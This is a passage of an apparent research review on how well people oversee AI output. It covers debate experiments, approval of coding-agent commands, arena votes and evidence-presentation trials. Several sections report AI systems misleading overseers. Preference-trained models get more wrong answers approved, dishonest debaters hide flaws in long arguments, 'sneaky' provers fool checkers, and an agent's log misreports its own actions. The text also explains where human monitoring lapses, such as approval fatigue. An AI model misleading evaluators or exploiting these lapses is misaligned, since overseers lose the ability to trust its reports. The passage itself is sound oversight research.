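Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The comparison is weak with so few people, but the two high scores suggest that skilled searchers could find the evidence in the time available and that many other participants lacked the skill.

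The failure to beat the model contrasts with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's data and found that, on factual questions, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't, without becoming better at judging its arguments. The advantage of working with a model will shrink as models learn the facts that people now contribute.

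### Debates that corrected mistaken beliefs

An October 2026 experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a more encouraging result. Participants answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They first reported a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In each condition, about half held the correct belief and half the mistaken one. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They chose again after reading a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which had access to the participant's belief.

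Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they were judging. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Even so, average confidence rose more with a consultant, from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, than with a debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

Starting below 50% makes improvement easier, because even people who switched answers at random would tend to move towards 50%. It is therefore more revealing to compare how often people abandoned wrong and right answers:

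| Protocol | Wrong at first, then switched | Right at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who read a debate were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, while people with a consultant were about equally likely to abandon either. This is good evidence that the debates conveyed information that helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The nine-point gap in final accuracy is weaker evidence, since a gap that size between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

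Most of the gain came from people with mistaken general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half still gave the wrong answer after the debate. They may have given the correct debater's arguments too little weight, but they also couldn't look anything up and had to decide which of two confident debaters had the facts right. Someone with a strong prior belief can also update correctly and still give the wrong answer.

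Debate helped much less when the judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. When the judges weren't told to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, and the smallest ones may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

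The questions in this experiment were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people could judge a long proof or an agent's log with the help of a debate.

### How both results can be right

Carro and colleagues' findings are compatible with Recchia and colleagues' because the two groups measured success differently. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people improved by about 16 percentage points after questioning the model, almost exactly as much as after a debate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment. Recchia and colleagues counted this as a failure because participants were still less accurate than the model. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers after a debate with their earlier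 answers and with those of people who had an unreliable consultant. Neither comparison shows whether people are more accurate after a debate than they would be if they agreed with a good model.

The experiments also differed in what participants knew about the AI system's opinion. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw or heard which answer the model favoured, and could use that as an easy cue. In the 2026 debates, each answer had an equally capable advocate, so participants lacked this cue and had to rely on the arguments.

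Both experiments also suggest that arguments for both sides help people who would otherwise be wrong. In one, their adviser had given the wrong answer, and in the other, they had started with a mistaken belief. An overseer who mainly wants to catch an AI system's errors might therefore value debate even if it doesn't raise overall accuracy.

Whether debate raises overall accuracy depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose judges are right 84% of the time after debates. Using their verdicts would improve on a system that is right 75% of the time, but would be worse than accepting the answers of a system that is right 90% of the time. If an experiment reports only a gain over consultancy with an adviser who is wrong half the time, an overseer can't tell from it which situation they are in.

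### Approving more wrong answers in the same time

The advisers in these experiments argued for an answer because the researchers told them to or because the model favoured it. Developers also train models on people's preferences, which rewards answers people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people evaluated a model's answers before and after this training.

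For questions about long passages, 35 evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For programming problems, 10 students had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

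| Task and training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on votes from a public comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, trained to pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model's training even though they tried at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

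The evaluators' checks had become less informative. Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test, but afterward wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing and less on understanding the code. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

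The programming result fits the idea that people fall back on an easy cue when the alternative becomes harder to interpret. But it doesn't show that evaluators gave the code too little weight, because they had little time to understand it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read that much, five times the limit, so evaluators could only search for relevant parts and judge whether the argument sounded right.

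There is a serious dispute about how the model came to be misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The system that scored the model's answers during training did not receive the passages. When the researchers fixed these problems and repeated one version of the training with a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores while becoming less accurate.

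In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend leaving the passages out of the scoring, arguing that people with limited time can't check long articles either. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations. Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but it doesn't change the finding that, with these answers and time limits, people approved many more of the wrong answers after the model was trained.

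### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

More time would have helped people with the passages, but it may not help with some longer arguments. In what AI safety researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument so long or complicated that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the mistake, even if the honest debater is sure there is one. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either.

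Suppose an AI system gives a 200-step argument that a new bridge design is safe. The argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. An engineer can check any step but has time for only ten. If the argument is flawed, ten steps chosen at random will all be correct 95% of the time, so finding no mistake raises the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 51%. Even if the engineer checked 150 steps and found no mistake, that probability would be only 80%.

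An opponent's objection may not help the judge much. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. If both would say it equally often, the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1. The lack of a rebuttal was useful evidence in the debates about short stories, but it also loses its value when a competent opponent couldn't have found the flaw.

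An engineer who remains unsure about the bridge isn't underweighting the argument, because the part that was checked is only weak evidence. It would be a mistake to treat a long argument as probably sound just because nobody has refuted it. Michael and colleagues recognise that some arguments may be too complex for judges to follow, and hope that judges would then say they are uncertain. Their most confident judges were overconfident, which gives some reason to doubt this.

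Their experiment couldn't test this problem properly, because debaters could read the whole story and quote the relevant lines. Carro and colleagues report that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 meant to reduce the problem. Testing whether human judges could use it successfully would require an experiment with arguments too long to check.

### Lack of time, access or skill, or too little weight

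Most of the errors in these experiments have explanations other than underweighting. The table separates the most likely causes.

| Finding | Most likely cause | Evidence of underweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest consultants deceived judges | No access to key evidence | None |
| Judges missed clear arguments in debates | Inattention, misreading or too little weight | Possible, in nine cases |
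| Moderately confident judges of debates were too cautious | Too little weight on the debate as a whole | Direct, but not specific to hard evidence |
| Research made people surer of wrong AI answers | Lack of search skill, or too much weight on supporting facts | Possible for contrary evidence that people found |
| People kept mistaken beliefs after a debate | Strong prior beliefs, or no way to check the facts | Possible |
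| Evaluators approved more wrong answers after training | Lack of time, and less informative tests | None |

The clearest sign of underweighting is the caution of judges who were less than 90% confident. But it comes from debates in which an opponent had already done much of the interpreting, so it doesn't support the idea that difficulty causes underweighting. A direct test would vary how hard a decisive quotation is to understand, ask judges what it implies, and compare their probabilities before and after they read it. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study already gave a probability after every round, so the study's design would need only small changes.

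## Votes, logs and interviews from everyday use of AI

People who use AI in everyday life ask questions they want answered and have their own reasons to check an answer or not. Records of this use rarely include the right answer, so they can show that someone preferred an answer or approved a command, but not whether that was a mistake.

### Votes for answers with more citations

Public comparison websites, often called arenas, collect many such judgements. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models side by side and votes for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12,652 votes on answers from models that can search the web. Its regression predicts the winner from the identities of the two models and from differences between their answers, such as length.

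Answers with more citations tended to win. One extra unit of citations on the researchers' standardised scale would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 55%, and one extra unit of length would raise it to 58%. Miroyan and colleagues also had an AI system check each claim in about 800 conversations against the page it cited. One extra unit of either supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) or irrelevant ones (0.27) would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

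Voters may not have opened the cited pages, or they may have opened them and missed the mismatch. Some irrelevant citations led to pages only loosely related to the claim, and in other cases the claim differed only subtly from what the page said. The votes don't show which explanation is right, or whether the citations caused anyone's vote. One model won 64% of its comparisons when it drew on more search results and 58% with fewer, but wider searching may have improved the answers and also added citations.

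Voters also seem to have considered what each question needed. The preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are broad and can lag behind the news. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The voters may still have been right where the experts disagreed, since only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from it.

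### Bold text, length and vocabulary

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured features that a voter can see at a glance, such as bold text, and others that a voter notices only by reading, such as varied vocabulary. In the analysis that included every feature, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 53%. The odds were 17% higher for varied vocabulary and 8% higher for length.

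Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds when people voted after a single question, but only 3% when they had asked more than one. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed (16% and 14%). People may rely less on appearance once they have engaged more with the answers. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Voters may have good reason to prefer a well-formatted answer, because clear structure can be part of a good answer and better models may produce more of it. Extra length went with 45% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, which would fit with some short answers having left out something useful.

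Other arenas show similar preferences, though the details differ. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives length a coefficient of 0.24, and headings, lists and bold text coefficients of 0.03 or less, in votes from Chatbot Arena. Longer and more formatted answers also did better in the votes collected for *RSI Arena* (2026).

The usual remedy is to adjust model rankings for style, as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* proposed. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusted rankings agree better with tests of ability, as one might expect if style were only a source of bias. The correlation between their ranking and an index of benchmark performance was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything they measured. The effect of the formatting adjustment could easily be due to chance. To separate bias from quality,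 researchers would have to show people the same content in different formats.

User satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of good judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review that argues for better support for overseers, cites a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In some of them, users' beliefs, values or actions became less well matched to reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

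### How often people open the sources

Unlike votes, browsing records show whether people opened a source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who let Pew Research Center record it in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers allowed for query type and differences between people.

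The 1% figure has technical limits. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which summaries appeared, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. They also counted clicks on only the first three sources, and a phone might show no sources until the user asked for more. These problems could have hidden some clicks, but probably not most of them.

A greater difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the summaries were wrong or how much depended on them. The median summary was 67 words long, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier report on the same data. The published click rates combine people checking when a film came out, who may sensibly stop after the summary, with people deciding whether to take a medicine, who have more reason to read on.

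People also rarely go from a chatbot to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used desktop browsing records from US households between October 2024 and July 2025. Households visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and for 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded click on a link from it. However, many sessions would have offered no source to open, because ChatGPT answers some questions without searching the web and people also use it for tasks such as drafting text.

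*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found higher rates in a user study of several chatbots. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

People can also check an answer without using its links. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tracked participants' browsing while they answered questions with a chatbot's help. Only 1% of the pages they opened outside AI tools came from the chatbot's links. Counting only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of their outside reading, some of which was probably checking. Looking elsewhere may even be better than following the links, since professional fact-checkers also leave the page to find out what others say.

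### Approving a coding agent's requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and users' replies show how they supervise these agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

Such a high rate may mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who judges every request correctly approves 970, and so does a user who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, but the second user approves about 29 of the dangerous ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing the share of dangerous requests each one approves, which ordinary logs don't contain because nobody has established which requests were dangerous.

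Anthropic measured how often people approve dangerous requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) rejected it. If people approve 97% of harmless requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, approval has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. So if 1% of requests were dangerous before review, about 0.9% of the approved ones still would be. The 97% comes from everyday users, who may behave differently from the testers.

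The testers had less to lose than most users because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the high approval rate partly reflects inattention.

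Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mitchell and colleagues call the tendency to stop paying attention after repeated requests "approval fatigue". Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because after 50 harmless requests a tester had good reason to think danger was rare and the next request less worth reading. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

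Users who don't read these requests closely are making a mistake only if reading them would be worth the effort. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading each request takes ten seconds. A user would then spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command they found. That is too long if the command would overwrite a scratch file, but well worth it if the command would delete a company's customer records.

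Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be easier to interpret than commands, but users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. The difference therefore shows that users don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't show that they find errors more reliably in plans than in individual requests.

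The 97% also leaves out requests that users never see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have switched from approving each action to interrupting when something looks wrong, which takes less effort but depends on noticing the problem.

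### What developers say about supervising agents

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also put much of their effort into planning. They described drafting a plan with the agent and correcting it over several rounds, and some wrote a crucial piece of the code themselves. Several then judged the finished work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said of an agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between."

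A good plan is some evidence of good work because it shows that the agent understood the task, but it can't show whether the agent then followed the plan. For the quiz program described earlier, the plan would have required answers to match the key exactly, whether or not the agent later began to accept answers with similar meanings. The plan therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that flaw, however carefully the engineer reads it.

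Several of the developers who treated passing tests as proof of correctness said that this works only if the tests are good. One thought that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then leave the code unread. They would still be checking the program, but with evidence that is easier to interpret than the code. However, agents sometimes write the tests as well. An agent that misunderstood the quiz specification could write tests that accept similar meanings, and its program would pass them.

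Most of the developers never made a point of following an agent's reasoning while it worked. When they looked at its log, they skimmed it, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. This may have been reasonable, because they usually gave agents small tasks whose results they could review at the end. They were also stricter with code for large existing systems than with prototypes. Similarly, the people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* checked less when little depended on the result.

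Some of them treated unfamiliar material in ways that are harder to defend. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when code used a library they didn't know, though being unable to interpret the code gave them no new reason to think it was right. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the results were similar, which risks counting shared evidence twice if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

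The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts let a defect through, because the researchers didn't check the developers' code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and short tasks may not reflect how people supervise agents that work for hours. The review by Mitchell and colleagues cites the same interviews as evidence that overseers take risky shortcuts and shares an author, Samir Passi, with the interview paper, so it isn't independent support for that finding.

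Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. The developers said that code was harder to understand when they hadn't written it, but that describes unfamiliarity with a particular program. Showing a lasting loss of skill would require evidence from the same people over a longer period.

### Where accounts and records differ

People say they open sources much more often than browsing records suggest. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. Even if those who said "always or often" clicked in only one visit in ten and everyone else never clicked, the overall rate would be 3.3%, assuming both groups searched equally often. That is more than three times the rate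 Chapekis and colleagues recorded.

The survey covered several countries, while the browsing data covered only one, and frequent searchers count for more in a rate per visit. Respondents may also have remembered the times they clicked and forgotten the many times they didn't. Many said they verified answers about health and politics through traditional sources, which might not involve clicking a link in the AI answer. Surveys and click rates can therefore differ even if respondents answered honestly, but it would be unwise to use the survey figure to estimate how often people check.

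Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking because people may click for other reasons, such as to read more about the subject. The Decoder reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users who clicked through to a source said they did so to verify facts. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources, but that figure includes people who don't use chatbots for news, so it can't be compared directly with the 33%.

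Developers' accounts fit the records better. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed readily admitted that they seldom watched agents at work, which is consistent with the high approval rate and the many sessions without permission requests. Some also said they read every line of the finished code. Approval logs can't be used to check this claim, because they cover commands and not the later review. Someone who approves every command without reading it may still catch faulty code in that review, but too late to stop a command that deleted a file.

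Even a complete record of what people read would not show how well they understood it. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that it all "looked legit". A log of that review would show that they had read all the code, but not whether they could have recognised a mistake in it.

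## Trials of ways to present evidence

If people neglect evidence because it takes too much effort to interpret, presenting it better should help them catch more errors, or catch them faster. Researchers have tested this by giving people similar AI output with different supporting material. The most important results are how many wrong outputs people catch, how many correct ones they reject, and how long they take. People's opinions of a design are a poor substitute for these measures, because some designs raised people's trust or confidence without making their judgments more accurate.

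### Drawing the route on the maze

The clearest success comes from the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). Online workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the system's suggestion, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. A wrong route always crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. In small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers). In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance substantially. If the estimates are in log odds, as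 they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times as high without the route, though the data are compatible with 2.4 to 16 times. Results for medium-sized mazes were inconclusive.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave another 170 people the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and compared them with the 170 who had seen it highlighted. The directions contained the same information, but people had to match each word to a square. In medium and large mazes, people given the list accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those given no route.

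A third comparison covered 286 people, 255 of them from the first two experiments. For 15 of the 31 new participants, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong. But the researchers could make the colour change at each mistake because they already knew where the mistakes were. To reliably highlight the line on page 31 of the quiz program's log, a tool would first have to find the flaw.

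In a fourth experiment, with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer, by a factor of about 2.5. The highlighted route cut them by a factor of about 12. Rational inattention predicts both effects, and the larger effect of the highlighted route suggests that making evidence easier to check can help more than raising the stakes.

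The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because people could see that a wrong route was impossible. But a language model can give a fluent, consistent explanation for a wrong answer. When ChatGPT did so in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw its explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make thinking harder to avoid, an approach called cognitive forcing. For example, an interface might make people wait before it shows them the AI system's explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance compared with two simple kinds of explanation, but users rated the most effective ones worst. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

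Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these designs also made people accept fewer correct answers, and that overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people without AI. The designs would be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants the right answer quickly, but they could still suit an overseer whose job is to catch rare, serious errors.

It is unclear whether the benefit lasts. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested such strategies within single sessions. An engineer who has to write down a prediction before every approval may stop taking the task seriously by the third week. The same doubt applies to feedback between rounds, which preceded better detection of silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

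### Showing more of the model's reasoning

Many AI systems now show their reasoning, or a summary of it, along with the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They gave 559 people ten logic questions like those in law school admission tests, chosen so that the AI system got half of them right. Participants had to consult the system at least once per question before answering.

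| What people saw | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate of own score | Average length of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 43 minutes |
| Summary of the reasoning, then the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 59 minutes |
| Full trace, then the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 51 minutes |

The summary raised people's trust in the system but not their scores. Given the size of the groups, the true gain in score is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a question. Sessions were longer for the groups shown either kind of trace, partly because they also had to rate the reasoning after each question.

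The full trace may have done harm, but the experiment can't show that its length was the cause. OpenAI's GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers took the full traces from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models scored five out of ten, but one model's arguments may have been clearer or more persuasive. People with the full trace also had to press a button to see the answer.

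People's confidence ratings were inaccurate in all three groups. Fernandes and colleagues measured the average squared gap between people's confidence in each answer and whether it was correct, so lower scores are better. The groups averaged 0.29 with the answer only, 0.30 with the summary and 0.34 with the full trace. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always stating 50%.

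According to Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, when explanations fail to improve decisions, some researchers blame people's lack of motivation or ability to engage with them, and others blame explanations that are too complex or misleading. These problems can combine, for instance when an explanation contains more information than people can take in.

Wrong explanations can also do harm when the advice they come with is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, such explanations led participants to pick up flawed reasoning, and participants knew less about how to do the task after the collaboration ended. An overseer who checks only whether the final answer is right would miss this harm.

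### Reorganising an agent's trace

An agent's trace is longer and messier than the reasoning behind one logic question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, reports three studies aimed at finding a better way to present these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and lists its steps beside screenshots.

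In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

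Closer reading would not have prevented every mistake. One participant believed the log's report that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust the agent anyway. The second case looks more like underweighting than a failure to read, although the participant may have felt that a practice task wasn't worth more effort.

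The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one completed, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

The full trace was always available beside the summary. The published percentages imply the following counts:

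| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but they took longest with it and turned to the original trace more often. The comparison is weak because each summary came with different tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants were also thinking aloud, which slowed them down.

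The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong output often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible sequence of steps is only weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. For the quiz program, a flowchart might read "write program, run tests, fix punctuation problem, run tests again", which sounds like good practice but leaves out the change that matters. A list of assumptions could include "answers with a similar meaning count as correct", and the engineer would see at once that this contradicts the specification.

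For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the old interface and four with the new one, with a target of five minutes per output. The published averages again make it possible to work out the counts:

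| Result | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, entirely because participants accepted two correct outputs with the new interface that they had rejected with the old one.

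The researchers express such differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap in the time taken to catch an error was 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives a *g* of −0.65 after the correction.

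These figures are very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface might save a minute and a half per error caught or save nothing. For accuracy, *g* was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could make accuracy moderately worse or much better. The increase in confidence when people missed an error had a *g* of 0.85 and an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the same 12 people made all 96 judgements.

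The increase in confidence is the most worrying result, although it is based on only 11 missed errors per interface. With the old interface, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have used low confidence as a reason to ask for a second opinion. With the new interface, confidence was almost the same in both cases, so a manager could no longer use it this way.

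The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly said that the agent had met it. Anyone who took the ticks as independent checks was therefore counting the agent's claims twice. Real tools would have to produce the summaries automatically, which could add more mistakes.

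A specification is a kind of review checklist, and there is little other evidence that checklists help people oversee AI. In the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, giving reviewers a security checklist brought no significant gain over asking them to look for security problems. A checklist might still help by directing attention to something the reviewer wouldn't have considered. For example, the item "Do answers have to match the key exactly?" would help the engineer if it prompted a test, but not if the agent had already ticked it.

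### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can train a model to write work that is easier to check, instead of reorganising its trace afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

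The researchers then trained a model together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model's reward favoured correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct when the model was in its helpful role, and wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it was in its "sneaky" role. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it had to learn to recognise increasingly subtle mistakes.

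Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the other model, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read, perhaps because a verifier that capable can check solutions that aren't clear.

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those the model had written before any of this training, and were correct much more often. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

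In later rounds of training, contractors correctly judged fewer of the sneaky solutions, which suggests that the training also made the model better at deceiving them. However, this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. If the result is right, a clear solution is good evidence only when the reader has some other reason to trust the model that wrote it. The approach also requires training problems with known answers, which fuzzy tasks don't have.

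*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the solution into a form that is easy to check, so the translation can become clearer without changing how well the first model solves problems. The researchers left proper tests with human readers for later, so it isn't yet clear how much the translations help people.

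### Counts instead of percentages

People can have all the numbers they need and still combine them incorrectly. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, one of the most thoroughly tested remedies is to present the numbers as natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts that show which larger group each smaller group belongs to.

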